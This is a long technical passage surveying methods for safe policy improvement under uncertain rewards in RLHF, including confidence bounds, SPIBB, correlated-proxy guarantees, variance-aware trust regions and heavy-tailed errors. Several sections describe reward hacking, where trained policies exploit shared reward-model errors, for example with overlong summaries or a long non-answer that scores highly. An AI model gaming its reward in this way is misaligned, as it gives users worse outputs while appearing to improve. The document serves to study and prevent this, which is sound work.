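This bound is cautious because it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. With 100 trajectories, δ = 5%, s = 0.3 and c = 1, it lies 0.17 below the average. A bound based on Student's t-test would lie only 0.05 below, but it assumes that the average is normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on such an approximation "semi-safe". They also offer a semi-safe version based on bootstrapping, which resamples the data to estimate how much the average varies.

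Choosing a policy and testing it on the same data makes the test unreliable. Suppose there are 100 possible responses whose true rewards differ very slightly, and the estimates have normal errors. A developer moves in the variance-aware direction whenever its estimated gain exceeds 1.64 standard deviations, which would give a 5% failure rate for a policy chosen in advance. But when the developer uses the same estimates to choose the best-looking of many directions, that direction passes almost every time, and about half of the moves make the policy worse. Thomas and colleagues avoid this problem by using a fifth of the trajectories to choose one candidate and the rest to test it once. If the candidate's lower bound is below the minimum, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" and the developer keeps the reference policy.

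In one experiment, an underpowered car has to climb a hill. With 50 trajectories and δ = 5%, the distribution-free version never changed the policy, but it found improvements with 900 trajectories. Across all the experiments, the share of trials in which the algorithm wrongly classified a policy as safe stayed below 0.6%.

The guarantee covers a single update. The original paper put the probability of at least one failure over k updates at no more than 2δ, but *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects this to kδ. At δ = 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 updates. The version that Thomas and colleagues recommend for repeated use also reuses old test data, so its strict guarantee no longer holds after the first change of policy.

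The test needs observations of the true reward. If a developer substitutes scores from the reward model used to train the policy, the test certifies only an improvement in those scores. The guarantee is also relative to the chosen minimum. The experiments set this minimum to an estimate of the initial policy's return. If such an estimate is too low, a policy worse than the reference can pass.

The number of possible responses doesn't appear in the bound, because the algorithm tests only one candidate. It affects the bound indirectly, through the weights, whose average square under π₀ is the coverage coefficient C(π) that Huang and colleagues use. If each token (a word or part of a word) that a language model generates multiplies the coefficient by 1.1, a 100-token response has a coefficient of about 14,000, and the weighted returns then usually vary too much to give a useful bound.

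A developer can avoid the weights by sampling from the candidate and asking people to compare its responses with those of the reference policy. With 1,000 independent comparisons, an observed win rate of 53.9% is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the true win rate exceeds one half. This threshold doesn't depend on the number of possible responses. But a policy that is slightly better on 60% of prompts and disastrous on the rest would pass, because a win rate doesn't measure the size of the losses.

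### The same uncertain reward for both policies

Instead of holding data back, a designer can use a guarantee that covers all policies at once. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, start from a set of plausible models that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. They assume that the rewards are known and the transitions between states are uncertain. With uncertain rewards instead, and a set U of plausible reward functions, their problem becomes

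maximise over π the minimum over r in U of V(π, r) − V(π₀, r).

The method can always keep the reference policy, whose worst-case gain is zero, so the best worst-case gain can't be negative. If U contains the true reward, the chosen policy is therefore no worse than the reference. The method keeps the reference when no other policy has a positive worst-case gain.

The older approach accepts a new policy only if its lowest plausible return exceeds the highest plausible return of the reference policy. Petrik and colleagues give an example in which this test rejects a policy that is better in every plausible case. Both policies pass through a state worth either +10 or −10, but the new policy earns one extra point beforehand, so it returns 11 or −9 where the reference returns 10 or −10. The test rejects the new policy because it compares −9 with +10, although these two returns can't occur under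 the same model. It would also reject the reference policy compared with itself, because −10 is less than +10.

The same thing happens with normal errors. If U is an ellipsoid of radius c around the estimate, the worst-case gain of a change d from the reference policy is, as before,

Rᵀd − c · √(dᵀΣd),

while separate worst cases give

Rᵀd − c · [√(πᵀΣπ) + √(π₀ᵀΣπ₀)].

In the earlier example with responses A and B, raising the probability of A from 50% to 60% gives an estimated gain of 0.05. The joint comparison subtracts 0.21c from this gain. The separate comparison subtracts 2.25c, about eleven times as much, because it also counts the uncertainty in behaviour that the two policies share. At c = 1 both amounts exceed the gain, so the change fails both tests.

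Mixing responses can guarantee an improvement over the reference policy even when no single response can. Suppose there are two plausible reward functions. Response 1 improves on the reference by one point under the first and matches it under the second, and response 2 does the reverse. Always giving the same response guarantees no improvement, but giving each half the time guarantees an average improvement of half a point under either reward function.

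When the transitions are uncertain, Petrik and colleagues prove that even finding the worst case for one given policy is NP-hard. This difficulty doesn't arise when only the rewards are uncertain and U is convex, because the gain is then linear in both the policy and the reward. AdvPO solves this kind of problem when its reference responses come from π₀, but without a stated δ.

For the hard case, Petrik and colleagues propose an approximation that assumes no error in the transitions for actions the baseline takes. It performed well in their simulations, where the baseline always took the same action in a given state. If the baseline gives every action some probability, the approximation removes all the uncertainty. A language model is close to this case, because it gives almost every response some probability.

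The guarantee weakens as the number of responses grows because U has to contain all their rewards at once. For 90% confidence, the radius c grows from the earlier 10.9 with 100 uncertain rewards to about 101 with 10,000. An estimated gain must exceed that many standard deviations before the method moves away from the reference policy. A model with a few reliable features needs a much smaller radius because the radius depends on the number of features. However, the guarantee then also depends on the features being right.

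### Copying the reference policy where data are thin

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017) use a simpler rule, SPIBB, in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*. SPIBB counts how often each action appears in the data for each state. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the reference policy's probability for that action. The method optimises the remaining probability as usual.

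Suppose a prompt has four responses, with reference probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% and estimated rewards of 1.0, 1.2, 3.0 and 0.2. The last two have too few observations for their estimates to be reliable. An unrestricted optimiser would always give the third response, whose high estimate may be due to luck. SPIBB leaves the last two at 20% and 10% and moves the other 70% to the second response. Its policy gives the last two responses as often as the reference policy does, so errors in their estimated rewards don't affect the estimated gain over the reference.

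This leads to a short proof for a single prompt with rewards between 0 and 1. Let K responses have at least N observations each. By the bound that Rashidinejad and colleagues use, all K estimates are, with probability at least 1 − δ, within

b = √( ln(2K/δ) / (2N) )

of the true rewards. If the method moves a total probability m, these errors can reduce the gain by at most 2bm. The estimated gain is never negative, because the reference policy is among the options, so the true loss is at most 2bm. With K = 100, N = 1,000, δ = 5% and m = 0.5, this is 0.064. The guarantee is thus "no worse by more than 0.064" rather than "no worse", unless the estimated gain is large enough to cover the difference.

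The theorem for problems with many steps has the same structure but much larger constants. For a grid with 25 states and four actions, returns between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and δ = 5%, its error term falls to 0.1 only when the threshold is about 33 million observations. Laroche and colleagues used thresholds such as 20 on a grid of this size, so the theorem doesn't explain the safety they observed in their experiments.

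That result is still good evidence for the rule. The experiments used 100,000 generated datasets for each setting and measured average performance in the worst 1% of runs. SPIBB stayed at or above the baseline almost everywhere, while ordinary learning produced very bad policies even from large datasets. The baseline took some actions so rarely that a large dataset contained them only once or twice, and the ordinary method exploited errors in the estimates for those actions.

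A variant of SPIBB lets the new policy reduce the probability of a rarely observed action but not increase it. In the four-response example, it would drop the fourth response and give the second 80% of the time. The variant loses the guarantee, because the fourth response may be better than its poor estimate suggests. It was still safer than the original in most experiments. A competent baseline tends to avoid bad actions, so rarely observed actions are often bad. When Laroche and colleagues collected the data with a random policy instead, the original did slightly better.

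SPIBB requires the reference policy's probabilities and data that record the true reward, but not the reference policy's return. Adding possible responses doesn't loosen the single-prompt bound, since only the K well-observed responses enter it, but it does make the method less useful. Hardly any full response from a language model appears in a dataset twice, so SPIBB would copy the reference policy almost everywhere. In a simulated helicopter task, Laroche and colleagues addressed this problem by counting similar states as partial observations of each other. Their neural-network version improved on the baseline both on average and in the worst 10% of runs when the threshold was at least 8, but its safety depends on whether similar states have similar outcomes.

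### When the score and the true reward are correlated

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace counts and plausible sets with one assumption, that the estimated reward R and the true reward r* have a correlation ρ > 0 over responses drawn from the reference policy. Let σ_R and σ* be the standard deviations of the two rewards over those responses. Then every policy π that gives no probability to responses that π₀ never gives satisfies

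[V(π, r*) − V(π₀, r*)] / σ* ≥ (1/ρ) · { [V(π, R) − V(π₀, R)] / σ_R − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) }.

Here χ² is the average of π/π₀ − 1 over responses drawn from π. Huang and colleagues define χ² as half this quantity.

To prove this, let Z and Z* be the two rewards after subtracting their averages under π₀ and dividing by their standard deviations. Both then average zero under π₀, so

E_π[Z − ρZ*] = Σ_y (π(y) − π₀(y)) · (Z(y) − ρZ*(y)).

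Multiplying and dividing each term by √π₀(y) and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[Z − ρZ*] ≤ √( E_π₀[(Z − ρZ*)²] · χ² ).

The average square on the right is 1 + ρ² − 2ρ · ρ = 1 − ρ². Rearranging for E_π[Z*], the standardised true gain, gives the theorem.

For example, suppose the scores are normally distributed under π₀, and the new policy keeps only the top fraction q of responses by score, in their original proportions. Then π/π₀ is 1/q for the kept responses, so χ² = 1/q − 1. The table gives gains in standard deviations.

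| Share kept | Estimated gain | √χ² | Lower bound on true gain, ρ = 0.8 | Smallest ρ for a positive bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 3.00 | −0.06 | 0.81 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 9.95 | −4.13 | 0.96 |

At ρ = 0.8, keeping the better-scoring half is certain to help, but keeping the top tenth might not. If the two rewards were jointly normal, the true gains would be 0.64, 1.40 and 2.13. The bound is much lower because it holds for every true reward with the given correlation, including one that differs from the score mainly on the responses that the new policy makes more likely.

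*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) optimises against this worst case directly. For a single step, with a as the estimated gain in standard deviations, a direct calculation gives the lowest possible true gain as

ρa − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − a²).

For the top half this is 0.28, slightly above the 0.25 in the table. But for any policy with a positive estimated gain, both expressions are positive exactly when a² > (1 − ρ²) · χ². Solving the worst case exactly can therefore change which of the certified policies a designer prefers, but it can't certify any others without more information than a correlation.

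Keeping the reference policy is allowed here too, because the bound is zero when π = π₀. Sometimes the reference policy is the only one with a guarantee. For every ρ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards, yet no policy has a positive bound.

The bound contains no δ. It holds for all policies at once, so choosing the policy by its score does not invalidate it. The uncertainty is all in ρ, which a developer can measure only by observing the true reward on responses from the reference policy. For rewards learned from preferences, ρ also depends on the arbitrary constant for each prompt. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 without these constants. Adding independent constants to the scores, with twice the scores' standard deviation, lowers it to 0.36. The bound for keeping the top half on each prompt then becomes negative, although the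 policy and its true gain have not changed. Subtracting the reference policy's average reward on each prompt from both rewards before computing ρ solves this problem.

The number of responses affects the bound through χ². If a prompt has K equally likely responses and the new policy always gives the same one, χ² is K − 1. With 1,000 responses and normally distributed scores, the highest score is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and a policy that always gives the highest-scoring response needs ρ above about 0.995 for the bound to be positive. As with χPO, the guarantee is useful only for policies that spread their probability over many responses the reference already gives.

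When a policy acts over many steps, χ² must compare how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there, because small differences in their action choices within each state can accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step drove glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action choices alone can rule this out. In the glucose experiment, the best χ² penalty on action choices produced a true reward of −74.8 thousand, worse than the reference policy's −72.6 thousand, while the χ² penalty on states and actions reached −47.6 thousand. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that gives one response per prompt, but not for a model that holds long conversations or uses tools.

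In their language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the estimate. The reference policy earned a true reward of 16.37, and unrestricted optimisation lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs with the KL penalty. These results use the penalty strengths that gave the highest true reward, which a developer who cannot measure the true reward could not identify. The theorem suggests a strength of σ_R · √(1 − ρ²), but they tried values down to a ten-thousandth of σ_R. A policy trained with such a weak penalty may well be better than the reference, but the theorem guarantees this only if the bound for that policy is positive.

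## What must be assumed about the reward distribution?

Banerjee and Gopalan's revision proves that, among quadratic trust regions, the one weighted by the reward covariance has the lowest degradation risk. The theorem assumes that the estimated rewards R are jointly normal and right on average, that the optimiser knows their covariance Σ, and that the policy takes a small step. If a trust region limits dᵀHd for some matrix H, its degradation risk on one prompt is then

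Φ(−vᵀr* / √(vᵀΣv)), with v = H⁻¹(r* − c·1),

where c makes the entries of v sum to zero. For the vanilla policy, H is the identity matrix. For the variance-aware policy, H is Σ, which gives the fraction its highest possible value. The fraction is a signal-to-noise ratio. A ratio of 1 means a risk of 16%, and a ratio of 2 means a risk of 2.3%.

The revision tests several of these assumptions on simulated bandits with known true rewards and variances. The simulated problems differ between tests, so only comparisons within a test are meaningful. For example, the vanilla policy has a risk of 3.4% in one test and 19.4% in another, even though the range of variances is the same.

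### Unequal variances

With independent errors, the variance-aware policy can only do better than the vanilla policy when the variances differ. Banerjee and Gopalan varied the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest and found these degradation risks:

| Variance ratio | Vanilla | Variance-aware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| 200 | 10.5% | 2.4% |

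The smallest variance stays at 0.1, so raising the ratio also adds noise overall, which increases both policies' risk. At ratios of 10 and above, the vanilla policy's risk is about four times the variance-aware policy's.

The formula shows what determines the size of the gain. Suppose there are many responses and their variances are unrelated to their true rewards. The variance-aware policy's signal-to-noise ratio is then higher than the vanilla policy's by a factor of

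√(arithmetic mean of the variances / harmonic mean of the variances).

This factor is 1.77 when the variances are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and the largest is 50 times the smallest. For the revision's bandits with 1,000 arms, the formula predicts risks of 18.6% and 5.7%, and the measured risks were 18.5% and 5.8%.

The simulations in the July 2025 paper seem to show a larger effect partly because the variance-aware policy takes shorter steps. Banerjee and colleagues report that the vanilla policy's return had 16 times the variance of the variance-aware policy's when the error variances lay between 3 and 100, and 1.5 times when they lay between 3 and 10. They shrink the variance-aware trust region until it fits inside the vanilla one, which shortens the steps. Shorter steps narrow the spread of returns without changing the degradation risk. If the error variances are uniformly distributed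 over those intervals, the signal-to-noise ratio improves by only 36% in the first case and 6% in the second.

### A covariance that has to be estimated

Multiplying every variance by the same number leaves the variance-aware direction unchanged. An ensemble can therefore understate every variance by a factor of ten and still give the right direction, as long as the relative variances are right. A small ensemble can get these badly wrong. In the revision's test with a variance ratio of 50, the vanilla policy, which ignores the uncertainty, had a risk of 3.4%. The variance-aware policy had a risk of 0.8% with the exact variances, 1.0% with variances estimated from twenty ensemble members, 1.3% from ten and 2.3% from five. With three members its risk was 5.2%, higher than the vanilla policy's.

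Three members do so badly because the method divides by the estimated variance. If the scores are normally distributed, an estimate from three members is less than a tenth of the true variance 9.5% of the time, and the response then gets more than ten times its proper weight. This happens 1.8% of the time with five members and 0.04% of the time with ten. With three members, the average weight is infinite. In their language-model experiments, Banerjee and Gopalan therefore raise any variance estimate below the tenth percentile to that percentile.

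They also varied the ensemble size when training the language model Qwen2.5-7B, using a separate reward model as the true reward. At the loosest trust region, the variance-aware policy's risk rose from 4.7% with twenty members to 10.7% with ten and 14.5% with five. But the vanilla policy's risk also rose, from 64% to 74%, although that policy doesn't use the variance estimates. Something other than the quality of those estimates must have differed between the runs, so the figures don't isolate the effect of ensemble size.

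A larger ensemble still misses part of Σ. Its members all learn from the same preference pairs, so their spread reflects randomness in training but not in which comparisons the developers collected. This omission is harmless if the missing variance is proportional to the measured variance, but nothing guarantees that.

### Correlated errors

The revision's proof allows errors on different responses to be correlated, whereas the earlier texts assumed they were independent. It uses the fact that if the errors are jointly normal with covariance matrix Σ, their sum with fixed weights v is normal with variance vᵀΣv. It then applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the inner product that Σ defines. Both steps work for any positive definite Σ.

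RAPO, the revision's algorithm, again assumes that rewards are independent across responses, because it uses only the variance of each response's reward. The full covariance matrix is hard to estimate. It contains N(N − 1)/2 correlations for N responses, and a sample covariance matrix computed from m reward heads has no inverse when N ≥ m.

Discarding the correlations can remove much of the benefit. Suppose one head scores every response to a prompt higher than another head does. With the full matrix, this shift has no effect because the entries of v sum to zero. With a diagonal matrix, it adds the same amount to every variance, which brings the ratios between them closer to 1. On the Chat data described earlier, this shared amount made up roughly 70% of a typical variance of 4. If two responses have a shared variance of 2.8 and variances of their own of 0.2 and 2.2, their total variances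 are 3.0 and 5.0, so the ratio between them is 1.7 instead of the true 11.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reduces these shifts during training by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of the two responses' scores in each pair. The penalty pulls every reward model towards the same constant. The paper uses it to make medians and minimums across an ensemble meaningful, but it should also make the raw variances more useful to RAPO.

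Other correlations can make the diagonal method worse than the vanilla policy. In one example, the true rewards are −1, 0 and 1, the error variances are 4, 1 and 1, and the first two errors have a correlation of 0.9. The degradation risk is then 18.1% with the full matrix, 18.6% for the vanilla policy and 19.9% with the diagonal matrix. These differences are small, but the theorem no longer guarantees their order.

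Another simplification in RAPO affects the constant c. The training program usually samples one response per prompt. If c came from that prompt alone, it would equal the response's own score, and the policy would receive no signal. Banerjee and Gopalan therefore compute one c for a whole batch of prompts, which they note works only if the rewards and variances are similar across the prompts. The arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores can violate this condition, because with a shared c, differences in the constant count as differences in quality. Sampling several responses per prompt would solve this but would take proportionally more compute.

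### Small steps and uneven reference policies

The theorem applies only inside an "interior" radius, within which no permitted policy can reduce a response's probability to zero. Beyond this radius, some probabilities reach zero and can fall no further. Which ones do so depends on the estimates, so the update no longer has the simple form behind the formula. The revision compares the risks at multiples of the threshold:

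| Multiple of the threshold | Vanilla risk | Variance-aware risk | Vanilla draws with a zero probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 25 | 3.3% | 0.9% | 97% |
| 200 | 9.9% | 2.8% | 100% |

At 25 times the threshold, almost every vanilla update removes at least one response, yet the risks are close to the predicted 3.5% and 0.8%. At 200 times the threshold, the formula is badly wrong. The variance-aware policy was clearly riskier than the vanilla one in one of 20 simulated problems, though it was still much safer on average. If the radius keeps growing, both policies eventually give only the response with the highest estimate, and the covariance makes no difference.

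For a language model, the threshold is too small to use. It is proportional to the square of the lowest probability the reference policy gives to any response. If a response has 100 tokens with a probability of one half each, the square of its probability is about 10⁻⁶⁰, far below the smallest positive number that single-precision arithmetic can represent accurately. Banerjee and Gopalan accept that the theorem doesn't cover practical updates to a language model. The simulation suggests that the theorem's conclusion can hold well beyond the threshold, but it used far fewer responses than a language model can produce.

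A reference policy that strongly favours a few responses causes a different problem. Under a variance-weighted KL limit, a small step has the form

d(y) ∝ π₀(y) · (R(y) − c)/σ²(y).

The factor π₀(y) concentrates the update on the most likely responses, so the update's success depends on only a few reward estimates. Banerjee and Gopalan tested this with 100 arms, making the reference probability of the arm in position i proportional to 1/i^α. All arms are equally likely at α = 0, while at α = 2 the first arm has a probability of 61% and the second 15%. The risk under variance-weighted KL rose from 5.8% at α = 0 to 37.4% at α = 2. The risk stayed at 5.8% under the covariance-weighted region and at 19.4% under the unweighted baseline, because neither update depends on the reference probabilities.

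The unweighted baseline is impractical for whole responses because it limits the squared change in each probability, and those squares are too small to compute. Plain KL, the realistic alternative, had a risk of 41.4% at α = 2, so weighting by the variances still helped a little. Dividing the score by π₀ would restore the best direction in theory, but the least likely response would dominate the update, because the highest and lowest reference probabilities among sixteen responses to one prompt typically differ by a factor of about 10²⁴.

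The theorem also assumes that the policy can change each probability separately, as long as the total stays at one. Training a language model changes its parameters instead, and each parameter affects many responses. The revision simulates this with eight arms and a limited number of directions in which the policy can move. With all seven possible directions, a trust region weighted by the covariance has a risk of 0.8%, compared with 9.2% for an unweighted region in parameter space. With four directions the risks are 5.7% and 12.3%, and with two they are 15.0% and 17.7%. The covariance-weighted region is the safest each time, but it can't move the policy in the best direction if the parameters don't allow it. In this test, going from seven directions to two added more risk than dropping the covariance did.

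### Errors that every reward model shares

The most serious assumption is that the reward estimates are right on average. If all the members of an ensemble overrate a response by the same amount, the shared error does not increase the variance between their estimates, so variance-aware optimisation does not correct for it.

Suppose three responses have true rewards of −1, 0 and 1 and independent error variances of 0.25, 1 and 1. Without a shared error, the degradation risk is 3.7% for the vanilla policy and 3.1% for the variance-aware one. If every reward model also overrates the first response by 3 points, the average estimates become 2, 0 and 1.

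For the vanilla policy, v is (−1, 0, 1), so the update lowers the true reward whenever the first estimate exceeds the third. This difference in estimates has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.12, which gives a risk of 81%. For the variance-aware policy, c is −0.5 and v is (−2, 0.5, 1.5). The weighted sum Rᵀv has a mean of

−2 · 2 + 0.5 · 0 + 1.5 · 1 = −2.5

and a standard deviation of 1.87. The policy gets worse whenever this sum is negative, which happens in 91% of draws. The variance-aware policy does worse because the overrated response has the lowest variance and therefore gets the most weight.

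In this example, the variance-aware policy is the riskier one whenever the shared error exceeds 0.47 points. But if the ensemble disagrees more about the overrated first response, with a variance of 4 instead of 0.25, the same 3-point error gives a risk of 67% for the vanilla policy and 50% for the variance-aware one. The method therefore helps against systematic errors only if they occur where the ensemble's members also disagree.

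Eisenstein and colleagues tested how far reward models share their errors. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed, then trained each one five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models per task and size. Their accuracy on familiar data was almost the same. On a summarisation task, for example, the largest models averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

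When one reward model chose the best of several responses, other reward models from the same pretraining run rated the chosen responses higher than models from different runs did. A shared pretraining run therefore leads to shared overestimates, and this gap didn't disappear with larger models. Training a policy on one reward model also made the others disagree more about the policy's responses, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

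These results matter for Banerjee and Gopalan's ensembles, whose members share everything except the final linear layer. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles whose members came from five pretraining runs worked better than ensembles whose members shared one run, and that both worked better than a single reward model. But even members from different pretraining runs shared some errors. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. In one example, every member gave a high score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. The models had all learned from the same preference data, so changing the random seed could not correct a misleading pattern in those data.

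A deliberate penalty can cause the same kind of harm as a shared error, because it also shifts the average estimates away from the true rewards. UWO, for example, subtracts λ times the variance from each reward. In the revision's bandit simulations with 100 equally likely arms, its risk is 19.8% at λ = 0.1 and 33.0% at λ = 1, compared with 19.0% for the vanilla policy. These simulations contain no shared errors for the penalty to correct. UWO might do better when high-variance responses also tend to be overrated.

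### Calibrating the uncertainty estimates

Checking the uncertainty against held-out ratings can reveal some of these errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model to predict quantiles of a response's rating instead of a single score, then uses held-out ratings to set the width of an interval around the prediction. If new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, a 90% interval contains the rating at least 90% of the time. This guarantee doesn't require normally distributed errors or even a good reward model, since a poor model gets wider intervals.

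The 90% is an average over responses, however. The intervals could be right for nine tenths of responses and wrong for the rest. If a policy then chose its responses from the remaining tenth half the time, coverage would fall to 50%. Pan and colleagues also prove that the intervals are reliable for almost every individual response, but only as the data grow without limit, and only if the predicted quantiles approach the true ones and the ratings for each response have a single peak. Optimisation changes which responses the policy gives, so neither guarantee automatically carries over to the trained policy. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe shift in the responses may make their intervals unreliable.

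Pan and colleagues' experiments measure accuracy on ordinary test data. On HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses, their model had a mean squared error of 0.387 on the half of the test set where it was most confident. An ensemble had an error of 0.433 on its own most confident half, and an ordinary reward model had an error of 0.611 on a random half. An ensemble's spread therefore helps predict its errors on familiar responses. Pan and colleagues also claim that their method reduces reward hacking, but the experiments they report don't train a policy.

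A well-calibrated interval may also measure the wrong quantity for the degradation-risk theorem. It has to cover individual ratings, so its width includes differences of opinion, whereas Σ describes only the error in the average rating. The interval's scale can matter too. Pan and colleagues compute a variance by dividing the interval's full width by a normal quantile and squaring the result. For normal errors they should use half the width, so their variances are four times too large. This common factor wouldn't affect the variance-aware direction, but their method compares the noise variance with the variation in scores, so the inflated variances reduce the weight it gives to every score.

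The same problem affects penalties such as UWO. Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuning λ may compensate for badly calibrated variances, but warn that calibration becomes essential if the designer sets λ to their theoretical value. They also point out that Bradley-Terry training usually reduces each comparison to a winner and a loser, so a response that people prefer 51% of the time can get the same label as one they prefer 99% of the time. Training on the annotators' stated confidence, with a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, keeps this information.

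### Heavy tails

The theorem assumes normal errors, but the same ordering holds for any elliptically symmetric distribution with the same Σ, because the risk is still a decreasing function of the signal-to-noise ratio. This includes some heavy-tailed distributions, such as a multivariate Student's t with finite variance. If the errors are skewed, however, a normal approximation can rank two policies by degradation risk in the wrong order, as in the earlier example of gains A and B.

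*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a different kind of heavy tail. It considers how one reward model's errors vary across responses from the reference policy, whereas Banerjee and Gopalan consider how the errors on fixed responses vary across reward models. Both descriptions can hold at once, because errors that are normal on each response can be heavy-tailed when pooled over all responses, if their variances differ widely between responses. For example, Student's t-distribution is a mixture of normal distributions with the same mean and different variances.

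A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score above any chosen value and a KL divergence from the reference policy below any chosen positive value. This policy gives responses with extremely high scores slightly more often. The KL divergence stays small because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, and if the scores are extreme enough, even a tiny probability of these responses raises the average to the chosen value.

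For example, suppose the scores under the reference policy exceed any x ≥ 1 with probability 1/x³. If a policy raises the total probability of responses scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, its average score rises by 15 points at a KL divergence of 0.15. If it instead raises the total probability of responses scoring above a million to one in 100,000, the average still rises by 15 points, but the divergence falls to 0.0003. With normally distributed scores of the same standard deviation, a 15-point rise requires a divergence of at least 150.

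If the true reward is light-tailed, the policy's average true reward can rise only slightly when the KL divergence is close to zero. Almost all of the rise in score then comes from the errors. In the limit, the policy is no better than the reference, so it fails under the revision's definition.

This result undermines any guarantee that depends on a KL limit alone. Chi-squared limits are less affected because they bound the effect of errors whenever the errors' mean square under the reference policy is finite, as it is in the example. There, C(π), the average ratio of new to old probabilities under the new policy, is about 100,000 for the first policy and 100 million for the second, so a chi-squared limit would reject both. If the tail were heavy enough to make the mean square infinite, this bound would no longer hold.

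Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty raises the average true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit. A response with a very high score is then likely to be good as well as overrated. If the error and the true reward are normal with equal variances, for instance, half of any increase in the score is, on average, an increase in true reward. Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems not to hold in practice. In Eisenstein and colleagues' overlong summaries, for example, the text that raised the score also made the summary worse.

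To check for heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open reward models. They used one of these, Starling 7B-alpha, to score another 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. Most of the scores looked roughly normal, although the result for Starling on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for the sequences that Starling would score highest. The best one they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model would almost never write it. Making the model write it 1% of the time would raise the average score by about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13. So they found no way to get extreme scores with a small KL divergence. However, the tests cover two fairly small models, and they measure the scores rather than the errors. Kwa and colleagues think light-tailed scores strongly suggest light-tailed errors, but they don't prove it.

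Kwa and colleagues note that even when heavy tails make harmful policies possible, training may not find them. A developer can also rule out this heavy-tail failure by capping the reward. A cap doesn't stop ordinary overestimates, because a policy can still favour any response that wrongly receives the maximum score.

### A correct prior or a large enough set

Bayesian methods replace these assumptions about errors with a prior over reward functions and a model of how the data arise. If both are correct, the calculated degradation risk is correct on average. If the model leaves out shared errors, the calculated risk can be far too low. In the three-response example, suppose the estimates equal their averages of 2, 0 and 1. Under a flat prior, the variance-aware step has a calculated degradation risk of 3%, but it lowers the true reward because the first response's true reward is −1, six standard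 deviations below its estimate.

A designer who suspected such an error could include it in the model. Adding a variance of 9 to the first response, to represent a possible shared error with a standard deviation of 3, reduces the variance-aware policy's actual risk across draws from 91% to 35%. But the designer has to know which responses to doubt, and the ensemble's agreement doesn't help with that.

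Worst-case methods depend instead on a set of plausible reward functions that contains the true one. A 99% ellipsoid around the three estimates has a radius of 3.4 standard deviations, which is too small to include the true rewards. The method still does no harm here, because it keeps the reference policy when no change has an estimated gain of more than 1.9 standard deviations. If the ensemble's standard deviations were half as large, the best estimated gain would be 3.7 standard deviations. Some changes would then exceed the 3.4 needed to be accepted, and all of them would lower the true reward. Smaller standard deviations therefore make the method less safe if they leave out the error the estimates share.

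Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation-based guarantee avoids this problem because a developer measures how the estimates correlate with the true reward instead of inferring their accuracy from agreement between reward models. In the example, the average estimates have a correlation of −0.5 with the true rewards under a uniform reference policy. The theorem behind the guarantee requires a positive correlation, so it would not support optimising on these estimates, however closely the reward models agreed.

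## Do conservative policies carry lower risk in language-model experiments, and what do they give up?

To measure degradation risk, researchers have to train many policies on different reward estimates and count how many are no better than the reference policy. They also need a substitute for the true reward. The 2024 preprint, the July 2025 paper and the revision all contain language-model experiments of this kind, and each uses another model's score as the substitute.

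### Forty GPT-2 policies per method

For the 2024 preprint, Banerjee and Gopalan trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue fragments of film reviews. Each prompt had two to eight tokens and each response at most ten. Each of the ten Gemma reward heads supplied the reward for four training runs per method, so each method produced 40 policies. The vanilla runs used ordinary PPO. The variance-aware runs multiplied the KL penalty on each response by the standard deviation of the ten heads' scores. A larger reward model, built on Llama-3-8B, then scored the trained policies.

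The variance-aware policies had a mean reward of 0.22 and a variance of 0.012, compared with 0.34 and 0.06 for the vanilla policies. The reference policy's mean was 0.19. Banerjee and Gopalan conclude that the variance-aware method is more stable and more risk-averse. It was more stable, but its degradation risk was probably higher. If each method's rewards are normally distributed, about 39% of the variance-aware policies fall below the reference policy's mean, compared with 27% of the vanilla ones.

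Lower variance reduces degradation risk only if the average gain shrinks by a smaller proportion than the standard deviation. Here the variance-aware policies had 45% of the vanilla policies' standard deviation but only 20% of their average gain (0.03 versus 0.15). They would have needed an average gain of 0.067 to match the vanilla policies' risk.

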